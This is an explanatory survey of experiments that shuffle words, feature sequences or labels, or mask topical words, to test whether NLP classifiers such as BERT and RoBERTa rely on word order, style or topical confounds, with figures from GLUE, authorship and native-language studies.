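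Testing only on examples the classifier originally got right makes the loss look bigger than it would on the whole test set, because shuffling can also correct wrong answers. Suppose a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 texts, and shuffling spoils 15% of its right answers and corrects 40% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy drops from 100% to 85% on the 900 texts, a retained share of 70%, but only from 90% to 80.5% on all 1,000, a retained share of 76%. The 38.3% that Sinha and colleagues found suggests that such corrections are common, at least with three labels.

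CoLA serves as a positive control, a test that should show an effect. If shuffling had left the grammar scores unchanged, the procedure would probably have been at fault, for example because the sentences were too short to scramble properly. The drop to 50.7% rules this out and shows that the classifiers can respond to word order when the task requires it.

But CoLA is an odd control because shuffling changes the right answer. It makes a grammatical sentence ungrammatical, so the classifiers were correct to label most shuffled sentences as unacceptable. They scored about 50% because they were graded against the original labels, half of which were "unacceptable". In the other tasks, a drop means that the classifier has lost or mishandled evidence about the original text. The drop on CoLA therefore doesn't show how far a score would fall on a task where word order determines what a sentence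 means.

Pham and colleagues also swapped just two nouns, which usually keeps a sentence grammatical but may change its meaning. For example, "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" became "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" On the five tasks other than CoLA, between 85.9% and 97.8% of predictions stayed the same. This is reasonable for SST-2, because swapping two nouns in a film review rarely changes the opinion it expresses. It is more worrying for QQP, where two questions with different meanings shouldn't count as duplicates.

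### Training and testing on shuffled text

Hessel and Schofield (2021), in *How effective is BERT without word ordering?*, fine-tuned and tested BERT on shuffled text, so that unfamiliar input would not lower its performance. They shuffled the training text into a new random order in every pass through the data. They also removed punctuation and capital letters, so the altered input contained slightly less information than the full bag of words.

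Accuracy was 79.8% on MNLI, 86.2% on QNLI, 86.7% on SST-2 and 60.4% on RTE, compared with 84.2%, 90.6%, 92.6% and 68.4% for BERT with ordered text. If the classes are equally common, the shares of BERT's above-chance accuracy retained are 91%, 89%, 86% and 57%. The share for MNLI is well above what Sinha and colleagues' figures imply, and those for QNLI and SST-2 are well above what Pham and colleagues found by shuffling at test time. The studies differ in other ways, but this gap would be expected if unfamiliar input caused part of the loss at test time.

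Even the grammar classifier did better than chance on shuffled text. BERT's CoLA score fell from 50.7 to 14.3, measured as a Matthews correlation on GLUE's scale, where guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 100. Some ungrammatical sentences contain the wrong words, not just the wrong order. For example, the words of "The cats sleeps", in any order, include no singular noun to go with "sleeps".

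GLUE also has a diagnostic set of examples grouped by linguistic phenomenon, which shows where the shuffled classifier failed. On double negation, as in "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", the score fell from 31.7 to −4.3, slightly worse than guessing. On quantifiers, such as the difference between "all" and "some", it fell from 61.8 to 46.1. Shuffling makes little difference to the overall score unless a test set has many examples of this kind.

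Hessel and Schofield had a practical reason to study shuffled text, since some libraries may publish only the word counts of copyrighted books and hospitals may be unable to release full records. They tested three tasks where privacy or copyright might matter, and shuffling the words raised accuracy on one of them. BERT sorted medical transcripts into 40 categories with 30.1% accuracy when the words were in order and 34.3% when they were shuffled. Simpler classifiers that averaged word vectors scored up to 39.4%. The category of a medical transcript depends largely on its vocabulary, so topic is legitimate evidence in this task and word order adds little.

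### What the classifiers used instead of order

Pham and colleagues looked for the cues behind predictions that survived shuffling in two tasks. For sentiment, they took the SST-2 sentences that RoBERTa labelled correctly in all five shuffled versions, about 65% of the set. They used LIME, which deletes words at random and estimates how much each one contributes to the prediction, to find the most important word in each sentence. About 57% of these words were in a dictionary of positive and negative terms. The sentence was always positive when the word was positive, such as "thrilling", and was negative 94.4% of the time when the word was negative.

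These percentages overstate how well a single word predicts sentiment. LIME picks the word that most supports the classifier's label, and in this sample that label was always correct. In a positive review containing both "thrilling" and "dull", it would normally pick "thrilling". The experiment makes it plausible that the classifier depended on sentiment words, but a fair estimate of their predictive value would require choosing words without using the classifier's prediction.

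The evidence for QNLI is stronger because it includes an intervention. RoBERTa has 144 attention heads, components that compare the words of an input with one another. Pham and colleagues found 15 that paired similar words in the question and the passage regardless of their positions. Switching off these 15 heads lowered accuracy from 100% to 75.5%, while switching off 15 random heads lowered it only to 97.0%. The classifier therefore relied heavily on word matching. This also explains why it accepted a passage containing "Phillips managed Apollo" as an answer to how long Phillips managed the Apollo missions, and still accepted it when the question was changed to how long Apollo managed the Phillips missions.

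Neither cue is a topical confound. "Thrilling" expresses the opinion that a sentiment classifier is supposed to detect, and it can occur in a review of any film. Matching words between a question and a passage is a crude way to find an answer, but it doesn't depend on a correlation between topic and label. These experiments show that models don't need word order for most GLUE examples, but they don't show that the models rely on topical confounds. A sentiment classifier that had learned the names of well-reviewed directors could have kept just as much of its score after shuffling as one that had learned "thrilling".

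### Putting the words back in order

A classifier might also stay accurate on shuffled text because the original order is easy to guess. Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021), in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, tested how well the original order can be recovered. Their program takes a bag of words and searches for the order with the highest probability under GPT-2, a language model that predicts each word from those before it.

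A sentence of ten different words has more than 3.6 million possible orders, so the program can't try them all. It starts from a random one and proceeds in steps:

1. It cuts the sentence in three to five places and considers new arrangements of the pieces between the cuts.
2. It uses the word probabilities that GPT-2 computed for the current order to estimate which rearrangements are promising. This is a shortcut, since moving a piece changes the context of other words.
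3. It has GPT-2 score a batch of 128 promising candidates in full and keeps the best one if it is more probable than the current order.
4. It stops when many steps in a row have brought no improvement.

In one example, a string beginning "the housed is 1967, period furniture" became a correct sentence about a restored building after seven improvements. The method is less reliable for long sentences. Whitammer and colleagues compared the results with the originals using BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share on a scale from 0 to 100. Wikipedia sentences of five to nine words without internal punctuation scored 77.4, while those of 40 to 49 words scored 31.4. Human judges found the meaning similar or identical for more than half of the sentences under 20 words, but much less often for longer ones.

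They then fine-tuned BERT on ordinary GLUE training data and tested it on the original texts, on randomly ordered texts and on texts that the program had put back in order. The table gives their scores, with retained shares in brackets. For comparison, the last column gives the retained shares from Hessel and Schofield's retrained classifier.

| Task | Original order | Random order | Inferred order | Retrained on shuffled text |
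|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.7 | 65.5 (64%) | 79.4 (91%) | (91%) |
| QNLI | 90.7 | 74.8 (61%) | 86.4 (89%) | (89%) |
| SST-2 | 91.9 | 80.7 (73%) | 86.0 (86%) | (86%) |
| RTE | 64.8 | 56.5 (44%) | 64.8 (100%) | (57%) |
| CoLA | 58.2 | 0.4 (1%) | 39.2 (67%) | (28%) |

On MNLI, QNLI and SST-2, where BERT scores high, restoring a likely word order and retraining on shuffled text preserved the same share of its above-chance performance, about nine tenths. This agreement suggests that BERT can achieve that share from the words alone, and that the much larger drop after random shuffling comes mostly from its difficulty with disordered input. The figures for RTE are less reliable because the score on intact text is only about 15 points above chance.

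Whitammer and colleagues conclude that word order adds little information to these tasks. Their program receives only the bag of words, so the sentence it produces can't contain more information about the label than the bag does. Its score is therefore a lower bound on what a reader could achieve with the bag. This supports the claim that word order is dispensable, but it weakens the claim that any classifier that stays accurate on shuffled text must be reacting to isolated words. A model could restore the sentence, interpret it and assign the same label.

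BERT doesn't seem to fully restore the word order by itself, since giving it the restored sentence raised its MNLI accuracy by 14 points. There are signs of partial reconstruction, though. Sinha and colleagues found that BERT's relatives labelled a permutation correctly more often when its words had neighbours of the usual grammatical kinds, such as a noun near an adjective. Older networks didn't show this pattern.

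The shuffled words of a CoLA sentence contain a good deal of information about whether the original was acceptable. If no arrangement of the words makes a grammatical sentence, the program can't produce one, so the restored text remains ungrammatical. This explains the CoLA result, which is surprising at first because shuffling should destroy evidence of grammaticality. A model that repaired its input before judging it wouldn't show the near-total drop that makes CoLA useful as a control.

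Word order matters less when few words are missing. In *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking*, Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022) used an artificial language with a known grammar to calculate the true probability of each hidden word, both from ordered contexts and from contexts sorted alphabetically. The two sets of probabilities were close when one word was hidden, but differed more as the number of hidden words grew. Language models with and without access to word positions showed the same pattern. The artificial language had a fixed word order, so the result may not apply to natural languages, but it suggests that a classifier could depend more on word order after a researcher masks some of the words.

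### Models pretrained on shuffled text

A model can restore word order only if it has learned what ordinary sentences look like. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) tried to prevent this learning by pretraining RoBERTa from scratch on books and Wikipedia with the words of every sentence shuffled. They then fine-tuned it on ordinary labelled text. Its accuracy was only 3.3 points lower on average than that of a model pretrained on ordered sentences. They also pretrained a model on words drawn at random according to their frequency, which removed information about which words occur together in a sentence. Its accuracy was 18 points lower.

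Most of the benefit of pretraining for these tasks therefore came from learning which words occur together. The shuffled model still learned word order during fine-tuning for some tasks. One was PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words but may differ in meaning because the words are in a different order. The shuffled model reached 89.7% on PAWS, compared with 94.5% for the normal model and 57.2% for a model with no access to word positions. Shuffling the fine-tuning text as well lowered accuracy only slightly on QQP and QNLI but noticeably on the other tasks.

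In the pretraining study, Sinha and colleagues also answer the objection about unscrambling. They argue that a model could recover only the most likely word order, while a sentence's meaning depends on its actual order. In an example from Whitammer and colleagues, the original sentence had an essay by Mao Zedong developing a thesis of Marx and Lenin, but the restored version had Marx and Lenin developing a thesis of Mao's. The restored sentence is grammatical and plausible by GPT-2's estimate, but false.

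Shuffling the training text doesn't remove every trace of word order. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) examined the same pretrained models in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* and found several remaining traces. RoBERTa splits uncommon words into pieces, and Sinha and colleagues had shuffled the words before this step. The pieces of each word therefore stayed together in the right order, and the model could learn from them that neighbouring positions belong together. Short sentences also kept some original word pairs by chance. A smaller trace remained even when the pieces themselves were shuffled, because some words occur mainly in short sentences, which links a sentence's length to its words.

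To measure how much order information the models' representations held, Ravishankar and colleagues trained a probe to decide, from the vectors of two words in an ordered sentence, which word came first. The probe was right 80.4% of the time with the normal model, 71.8% with the shuffled model and 50.2% with the model that had no access to positions. Some order information had therefore leaked into the shuffled model, mostly about close neighbours, which makes that model a weaker guarantee against unscrambling than it first appears.

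They also tested the models on harder tasks. In WinoGrande, the classifier has to work out who a pronoun refers to, as in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". Both names go equally well with the other words, so the answer depends on who explained the theory to whom. Shuffled pretraining lowered accuracy from 62.9% to 55.7%, a retained share of 44%. On ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension test, it lowered F1 from 73.5 to 61.1. Both datasets had been filtered to remove examples that a program could solve from simple word associations, which may be why order mattered more than in GLUE.

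Three years after the first experiments, the small effect of shuffling on other tasks still had no settled explanation. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) tests the same shuffled models on word analogies and finds that most kinds of shuffling raised or lowered the scores only slightly. It lists three possible reasons: the tasks may not need word order, the models may make little use of it, or the shuffling may leave the essential part of it intact.

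### What a shuffle can show when a model can unscramble

The models in all these experiments are small by current standards. RoBERTa's basic version has 125 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and the largest language models now have thousands of times as many. Gupta and colleagues found that larger models of the BERT family were no more sensitive to their alterations than smaller ones, but they compared only two sizes. Larger models did restore word order better. On newspaper sentences, Whitammer and colleagues' program had a BLEU score of 47.2 with the smallest version of GPT-2 and 54.6 with the second largest. The largest scored 53.6, but with different search settings. Current models can probably unscramble text much better, but we can't infer from the results for BERT and GPT-2 how often they do so when they classify a shuffled text.

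If a model that can unscramble sentences keeps its score when the words of the test texts are shuffled, the words alone were enough for that model to find the label. But this doesn't suggest that the model used keywords, since it may have reconstructed the sentences and judged their meaning. The result is therefore weaker evidence of a topical shortcut than it would be for a simple classifier.

A classifier that can't restore word order, such as one that averages a fixed vector for each word, provides a useful comparison. Hessel and Schofield report that one such classifier reached 80.0% on SST-2, a retained share of 70% relative to BERT with ordered text, so most of the performance above chance doesn't require restoring word order. On MNLI it reached 56.0%, a retained share of 45%, while BERT retrained on shuffled text kept 91%. BERT's advantage could come from restoring word order or from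 better matching of words between premise and hypothesis, and the scores alone don't show which. When a topical confound is suspected, a high score from the simple classifier is more informative because sentence meaning can't explain it.

Unscrambling matters less when the target property is style, because a language model restores the order that is most likely in general, not the one a particular author chose. If two authors differ only in where they put "however", a model that restores their shuffled sentences will tend to put it in the same place for both, which removes the difference. An authorship classifier that keeps its score after shuffling is therefore using something in the bag of words, whether topical or not. Unscrambling matters more for veracity, because a model may recover a claim from its shuffled words and then judge whether it is true.

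Pairs of texts with the same words but different labels provide a stricter test. If a dataset consists of such pairs, each shuffled text could equally well have come from either member of its pair, so no classifier can score above 50% on the shuffled texts, however well it unscrambles them. Any score above 50% on the intact texts must come from word order. "The brewery bought the bakery" and "The bakery bought the brewery" form such a pair if the labels are true and false and only one of the purchases happened. The two sentences also have the same topic, so a classifier that labels both correctly can't be relying on a topical confound.

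## Experiments that shuffle sequences of computed features or labels

Shuffling can also test classifiers whose input is numbers computed from a text rather than its words. *HALT* (2026) describes a detector of hallucinations, false statements that a language model makes up. For each token the model writes, the detector receives the log-probabilities of the chosen token and 19 alternatives, along with features such as the entropy of these probabilities. It treats these values for successive tokens as a time series.

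A classifier trained on a sequence of computed features, such as token probabilities, may rely on their order or only on their values. Shuffling each sequence and retraining the classifier tests which it is. If the score barely drops, the values are enough. Those values can be confounded with topic, since an article full of drug names contains many improbable tokens wherever they occur. Sorting the sequence tests the same thing, because it also keeps the values and discards their original order.

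A sequence model may outperform a classifier that receives one token at a time because it uses token order, or only because it receives more tokens. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports both the total gain and the part due to order. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step, had an AUC 11 points higher than a classifier that classified each token separately from the same features. Token order alone accounted for 44% of this gain, or about 5 points. Some of the features were running averages and changes between tokens, so even the single-token classifier had some information about order.

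Shuffling a sequence can't change some statistics, such as its maximum. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) measures a language model's instability at each step of its reasoning and uses the highest value as a summary. Shuffling the instability values can therefore test only measures that depend on order, such as the position of the peak. The paper's other control shuffles the model's token probabilities and then recalculates instability. This can change the maximum, because instability depends partly on how far the probabilities move from one step to the next.

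### Garden-path sentences

Storer and Zimmerman's experiment shows how much a large drop after shuffling can establish. "The manager knew the answer was wrong" is a mild garden-path sentence because readers may think "the answer" is what the manager knew until they reach "was". Adding "that" after "knew" prevents the misreading and gives a matched control.

To trace a sentence's trajectory through RoBERTa, Storer and Zimmerman recorded, after each added word, the vector of a special marker that the model places before every text and that reflects the whole input so far. If vₙ is the marker's vector after n words, each step of the trajectory is

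dₙ = vₙ − vₙ₋₁

A garden-path sentence and its control have identical trajectories until the ambiguity begins. The trajectories differ most around the ambiguous words, then move closer together again. Storer and Zimmerman called this bend a "U-turn" and suspected that a classifier could recognise it.

Their classifier was a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the sequence and can respond to patterns across neighbouring steps. Trained on 80% of one collection of sentences, it classified the remaining 20% with about 98.5% accuracy and a second collection with 99.8%. The marker wasn't essential, since using trajectories of the sentence's first word instead gave 97.8% and 99.7%. Retraining on shuffled trajectories of the marker lowered accuracy on the first collection from about 98.5% to about 56%.

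The drop rules out the explanation that the network got its high score from a cue it could have learned equally well from the steps in any order. But the network may still have detected the "that" in the controls by its position. In the sentences Storer and Zimmerman plotted, the critical region was always at the third word. A network can learn what a particular step looks like when "that" is added there, and shuffling removes this cue along with the U-turn. Storer and Zimmerman acknowledge that they haven't definitively shown that the network responds to the U-turn.

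A classifier that ignored order might have done better than 56% on the shuffled steps, because their sum survives shuffling:

(v₂ − v₁) + (v₃ − v₂) + … + (v_N − v_N₋₁) = v_N − v₁

The intermediate vectors cancel, leaving the difference between RoBERTa's representations of the full sentence and of its first word. This difference may indicate whether the sentence contains "that".

Some of Storer and Zimmerman's other measurements also ignore order. The distribution of the total distance that each word's vector travelled as the sentence grew did not differ significantly between garden-path sentences and controls (p = 0.21). Neither did the straight-line distance from start to finish divided by that total (p = 0.08). The difference was significant only when they multiplied this ratio by the number of steps (p = 0.02), which an added "that" increases. These results suggest that the amount of movement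 alone can't explain 98.5% accuracy. There could still be a cue in the direction of movement, which the identity of an added word would be most likely to affect.

### A shuffle that also changed the content

A shuffle tests the effect of order only if it changes nothing else. Romei de Socio, Pozzato and Merlo (2026), in *TRACTA*, warn that one of their own shuffles failed this condition. Their benchmark contains 200 simulated military operations, each with 96 time steps. A recurrent network receives 40 numbers per step, describing how events such as cyberattacks and supply delays affect 20 capabilities. It uses eight consecutive steps to predict whether a pattern of damage is present at the last of them (the pattern-detection task) or will be present 3, 6 or 12 steps later (the early-warning task).

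| Task | What they shuffled | Original macro-F1 | Shuffled macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | The eight steps in each window | 0.686 | 0.675 |
| Run classification | All 96 steps, which the network sees together | 0.787 | 0.731 |
| Pattern detection | All 96 steps, before cutting out the windows | 0.785 | 0.542 |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. On early warning, the network did almost as well with the shuffled sequence as with the original, so it hardly needed the order of the eight steps. Earlier events could still have influenced its predictions, because half of the numbers in each step describe the accumulated state of each capability.

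The much larger drop on pattern detection can't be attributed to order, because the shuffle also changed what each window contained. After the shuffle, each window held eight steps drawn from the whole operation. On average, a window kept only about 0.7 steps (8 × 8/96) from its original eight, and some of the new ones came from later in the operation. Romei de Socio and colleagues therefore describe the result as the effect of corrupting the whole run. Shuffling within the windows, as they did for early warning, would have kept the content fixed.

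### Permuting the labels

Researchers can also leave the texts intact and shuffle their labels. This is the usual permutation test, which estimates how often a classifier would reach its score if texts and labels were unrelated:

1. Train and test the classifier with the real labels and record its score.
2. Shuffle the labels among the texts, train a new classifier and record its score.
3. Repeat the second step many times, say 999.
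4. Count the shuffled runs that score at least as high as the real one, add one, and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value.

In the corpus where topic identifies the author 90% of the time, this test would give a p-value of 0.001, the lowest possible with 999 shuffles, even though the classifier would be using only topic. With 200 test texts, the scores for shuffled labels would cluster around 50% with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, and none would come near 90%. Shuffling the labels breaks every link between texts and labels, so a topical confound can produce a low p-value as readily as a difference in style can.

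*Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) studies the label-shuffling test alongside a more restricted one, which shuffles the values of each feature among examples of the same class. Suppose half of each author's texts have long sentences, and half of each author's texts have rare words. Author A uses rare words only in texts with long sentences, and author B only in texts with short ones. Neither feature identifies the author alone, but the two together always do. Shuffling the rare-word values among A's texts, and separately among B's, leaves the frequency of each feature unchanged for each author but breaks the link between the two features. A classifier that scored 100% by combining them would drop to about 50%.

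If the score doesn't drop, the classifier gains nothing from dependencies between features. A classifier that recognises A by a topic word such as "gardening" would score the same after this permutation, because A's texts would still contain the word just as often. The same is true of a classifier that relies on a style word such as "whilst". The test can therefore show whether a classifier combines features, but not whether those features concern topic or style.

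### Labels that come in runs

The ordinary permutation test also assumes that the labels are exchangeable, meaning that if texts and labels were unrelated, all arrangements of the labels would be equally likely. Successive passages of a book break this assumption because they tend to share a theme.

Suppose a document has 20 passages, the first ten by one author and the last ten by another, and a program with no information about the authors divides it at exactly that point. If every way of choosing ten passages out of 20 were equally likely, the chance of this match would be about 1 in 92,000. But if the program were following a theme that changes once, at a random point, the chance would be 1 in 19, and the match would be much weaker evidence that the program had detected a difference between the authors.

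In *Estimating the Influence of Sequentially Correlated Literary Properties in Textual Classification*, Yoffe, Dershowitz and colleagues (2025) designed a test of whether a division of a text reflects authorial style or could arise from themes that continue from one passage to the next. Instead of shuffled labels, they used surrogate labels, which are random sequences meant to have runs like those in the classifier's output.

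In their main experiments, they took two texts, cut one into segments and inserted these at arbitrary places in the other. They removed punctuation and most names, then divided the mixture into passages of equal length. A clustering program sorted the passages into two groups, using the frequencies of common word or character sequences. The test then proceeds as follows:

1. Write the groups as a sequence L of m zeros and ones, in the order of the passages, and measure how well they agree with the true sources.
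2. For every distance ℓ, calculate how strongly labels that far apart vary together. This is the autocovariance, A_ℓ = (1/m) Σ (L_j − L̄)(L_{j+ℓ} − L̄), where L̄ is the average label.
3. Draw m random numbers from a multivariate normal distribution with mean L̄, in which the covariance between positions i and j is A_{|i−j|}.
4. Turn numbers above 0.5 into ones and the rest into zeros. This gives one surrogate sequence.
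5. Make 1,000 surrogates and measure how well each agrees with the true sources. The p-value is the share that agree at least as well as the program's groups.

A low p-value means that runs of similar passages are unlikely to explain the agreement. Yoffe and colleagues applied the test to 50 pairs of texts by different authors and 55 pairs by the same author, including works by Austen, Dickens and Tolkien. A significant result for a same-author pair is a false positive. The table counts a pair as positive if at least one combination of settings, such as passage length, gave a significant result.

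| Features and method | Positive pairs, different authors | Positive pairs, same author |
|---|---|---|
| Word sequences, clustering | 100% | 29.1% |
| Word sequences, trained classifier | 100% | 100% |
| Character sequences, trained classifier | 100% | 89.1% |
| Neural style vectors, clustering | 100% | 38.2% |

The trained classifier was General Imposters, a standard authorship method. It learned from passages labelled by source, so it could use anything that distinguished two books, including their plots. Clustering used no labels and produced far fewer false positives. The figures in the table overstate the error rate of a single test, because each pair had many chances to test positive. Across all settings, clustering by word sequences gave a positive result 44.0% of the time for pairs by different authors and 7.9% of the time for pairs by the same author.

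Comparison with surrogates can't rule out false positives caused by differences other than authorship. Clustering separated *David Copperfield* from *Oliver Twist*, both by Dickens, with about 90% agreement, where chance is 50%, and a p-value of about 0.01. The features that separated them were mostly signs of first-person and third-person narration, since Copperfield tells his own story.

A difference in topic could produce the same result. When researchers insert passages from one novel into another, the subject changes where the source does. A program that grouped passages by subject would therefore match the sources far better than surrogates whose runs begin and end at random. The test guards against themes that line up with the authors by chance, but not against topics that change whenever the author does. A significant result is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a claim about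 style.

The surrogates also have shorter runs of the same label, on average, than the original sequences, because turning correlated normal values into zeros and ones reduces their correlation. If half the labels are ones and neighbouring labels have a correlation of 0.8, neighbouring surrogate labels have a correlation of (2/π) arcsin 0.8, or about 0.59. Chance agreement with the true sources then looks rarer than it is, so the test is too lenient.

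### Labels that belong to people

Medical recordings have a similar problem because many of them come from the same person. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, examined voice recordings from 11 people with Parkinson's disease and 11 without, with at least 100 recordings per person. They split the recordings at random, so every person's voice could appear in both the training and test sets. A classifier distinguished patients from controls with an AUC of 0.952.

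They then shuffled the diagnoses among the people, giving all of a person's recordings the same new label. The new labels had nothing to do with the disease, but the median AUC was 0.954. The classifier could score this well by recognising each voice and recalling its label. An ordinary permutation test, which shuffles the labels of individual recordings, would have missed the problem. It breaks the labels' link with the speaker as well as with the disease, so the scores would have fallen to about 0.5, and 0.952 would have looked like evidence that the classifier could detect the disease.

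With data from a task in which participants tapped on a phone screen, the classifier again recognised individuals. But this time it did better with the real diagnoses than with nearly all the shuffled ones (p = 0.014), so it had also learned something about the disease.

The same method would work for a corpus in which every article from a publisher has the same label. A researcher could shuffle the labels among publishers, so that each publisher's articles still share one label, and retrain the classifier on a random split of the articles. If it scored as well as before, recognising publishers would be enough to explain the original result.

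## Experiments that mask or delete topical words

Shuffling leaves words like "Sweden" and "gardening" in a text, so it can't show whether a classifier needs them. To find out, researchers delete topical words or mask them with a placeholder. As with shuffling, they can alter only the test texts or also retrain the classifier on altered texts. The results depend heavily on which words they treat as topical.

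### Place names in Reddit posts

Kumar and colleagues' classifier, which took mentions of Sweden as a sign of a Swedish author, learned from about 260,000 English Reddit posts in forums about Europe. All posts in the study had at least 50 words and were written by native speakers of ten languages, including English. The languages were equally common, so chance accuracy was 10%. The classifier was right on 52.5% of new posts from the same forums (in-domain) and 25.7% of posts from unrelated forums (out-of-domain).

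To find the words behind the gap, they calculated a log-odds score for each word and language, with an adjustment for rare words. The score is high when a word is much more common in posts by speakers of that language than in other posts. Almost all the top words were geographical. The list for Finnish included "finland", "helsinki", "sauna" and "nokia", and the one for Dutch included "amsterdam" and "bike". They then replaced the top words for each language with a placeholder.

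| Words masked per language | Masked at test only, in-domain | Masked at test only, out-of-domain | Retrained, in-domain | Retrained, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 25.7% | 52.5% | 25.7% |
| 20 | 32.8% | 21.0% | 38.7% | 21.9% |
| 50 | 31.6% | 20.4% | 36.4% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 30.1% | 19.7% | 35.8% | 21.2% |
| 200 | 28.5% | 18.7% | 34.7% | 20.8% |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that the classifier had mainly learned topics. The first 20 words on the list mattered, since masking them at test time lowered in-domain accuracy by almost 20 points. But the retained share was still 54%, or 68% after retraining. The remaining accuracy could come from style or from topical words further down the list.

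The out-of-domain scores suggest that some of it was topical. After retraining without the top 20 words, the classifier still did 16.8 points better in-domain than out-of-domain, compared with 26.8 points before masking. If the forums differed only in topic and masking had removed every topical cue, the gap would have closed. A simpler classifier that used only function words, part-of-speech sequences and sentence length had a gap of 2.7 points, but it was much less accurate, at 21.2% in-domain and 18.5% out-of-domain.

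### Training a classifier to ignore topics

Kumar and colleagues also tried to stop the classifier from learning topics in the first place. They began by estimating how strongly the words of each post pointed to each language. For a word w and language y with log-odds score lo(w, y), they set

p(w | y) ∝ σ(lo(w, y))

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Multiplying these values over all the words in a post, then rescaling the products to add up to 1, gives a probability for each language. A post about Helsinki gets a high probability for Finnish, whoever wrote it. They treated these ten probabilities as the post's topic.

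Their system has an encoder and two networks that read the vector it produces for each post. The classifier predicts the author's language, and the adversary predicts the topic. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Train the encoder and classifier in the usual way.
2. Freeze the encoder and train a new adversary to recover the topic from the vector.
3. Freeze the adversary. Train the encoder and classifier to predict the author's language while pushing the adversary's output towards equal probabilities for all languages.
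4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

With a single adversary, step 3 only changed how the encoder represented the topics, so the adversary could learn to detect them again in the next round. Kumar and colleagues therefore kept all the earlier adversaries and picked one at random for each update in step 3.

They tested the method on the Reddit posts and on TOEFL17, a collection of English essays by native speakers of 11 languages who were applying to university. The essays answered eight prompts, and the essays on each prompt in turn served as the out-of-domain set.

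| Dataset | Ordinary classifier, in-domain | Adversarial, in-domain | Ordinary classifier, out-of-domain | Adversarial, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL17 | 62.0% | 61.9% | 58.3% | 60.4% |
| Reddit | 52.5% | 48.8% | 25.7% | 22.9% |

On the essays, the method gained 2.1 points on new prompts with almost no loss of in-domain accuracy. On Reddit, it lost accuracy both in-domain and out-of-domain, though less than retraining on masked posts did. One possible reason for the out-of-domain loss is that topics also help a little in the unrelated forums, where a Greek author may still mention Greece.

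The adversarial classifier depended less on place names. Masking the top 20 words at test time lowered its in-domain accuracy by 10.1 points, about half the loss of the ordinary classifier. Kumar and colleagues found that its attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to the vector, were highest for function words such as "the" and "in". But "greece", "romania" and "finland" still ranked near the top when they measured how sensitive the prediction was to each word.

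### Replacing content words with placeholders

Authorship researchers usually mask far more than place names. In 2017, Efstathios Stamatatos proposed text distortion, which keeps only the most common English words. It replaces all remaining words with asterisks, either one per word or one per letter, and every number with a hash sign. Punctuation stays, which leaves much of the sentence structure visible.

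Halvani and Graner (2020), in *POSNoise*, argued that text distortion discards too much style and proposed keeping words according to their function instead of their frequency. Their program keeps function words, contractions, linking phrases such as "in contrast", and verbs with little meaning of their own, such as "get" and "make". It replaces other nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with a symbol for their part of speech. The sentence "Therefore we add another operator to erase this function" comes out as follows, with the parts of speech spelled out:

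- Text distortion: `* we * another * to * this *`
- POSNoise: `Therefore we VERB another NOUN to VERB this NOUN`

They compared POSNoise with text distortion on authorship verification, the task of deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. They tested six verification methods on seven collections and limited text distortion to the 170 most common words. POSNoise gave higher accuracy in 34 of the 42 comparisons. For example, one method that relies on text compression was right 78.2% of the time on intact research papers, 77.5% with POSNoise and 67.5% with text distortion. On forum posts where the texts in each comparison came from different subforums, POSNoise raised that method's accuracy from 83.2% to 85.9%, perhaps because differences in topic had been causing errors.

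Keeping more words also raised the accuracy of text distortion. With 1,000 common words instead of 170, the compression method scored 76.8% on the research papers. But the longer list included words such as "system", "data" and "information", so Halvani and Graner tested how much topic information remained by training a separate classifier to sort news articles and online questions by topic after the same masking. This classifier became more accurate as the list grew, so the extra authorship accuracy may have come partly from topic.

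The same check showed that function words also carry information about topic. A classifier given only function words identified the topic of 56% of texts in AG News (four topics, so chance is about 25%), 35% in Yahoo Answers (ten topics, about 10%) and 70% in a BBC collection (five topics, about 20%). For example, a sports report and a company report differ in how often they use "he" or "its". An authorship classifier that uses only function words could therefore still benefit from a topical confound.

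### Classifying texts by their stop words

In *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) removed everything except stop words, which are very common words that search engines and other programs often ignore. They shuffled the remaining words in each text, then trained and tested BERT on the result. All six tasks had two equally common classes, so random guessing would be about 50% accurate.

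| Task | Full text | Shuffled stop words | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp: positive or negative business review | 97.6% | 77.3% | 57% |
| IMDB: positive or negative film review | 94.2% | 68.7% | 42% |
| Rotten Tomatoes: positive or negative film review | 85.2% | 60.5% | 30% |
| SST-2: positive or negative film review | 92.4% | 60.3% | 24% |
| Twitter: positive or negative emotion | 98.4% | 57.8% | 16% |
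| BoolQ: yes-or-no question about a passage | 66.9% | 63.1% | 78% |

The retained share for BoolQ is high mainly because BERT did poorly on the full texts. The results for Yelp and IMDB are more surprising, since words like "the", "of" and "was" don't seem to show what a reviewer thought of a restaurant or a film.

Liusie and colleagues describe the stop words as spurious features with no causal link to the label, which is too strong a claim for sentiment. Their stop word list, taken from the language-processing software library NLTK, includes "not", "no" and "very". A reviewer who writes "not good" or "no flavour" is expressing an opinion, and the "not" or "no" remains after the deletion.

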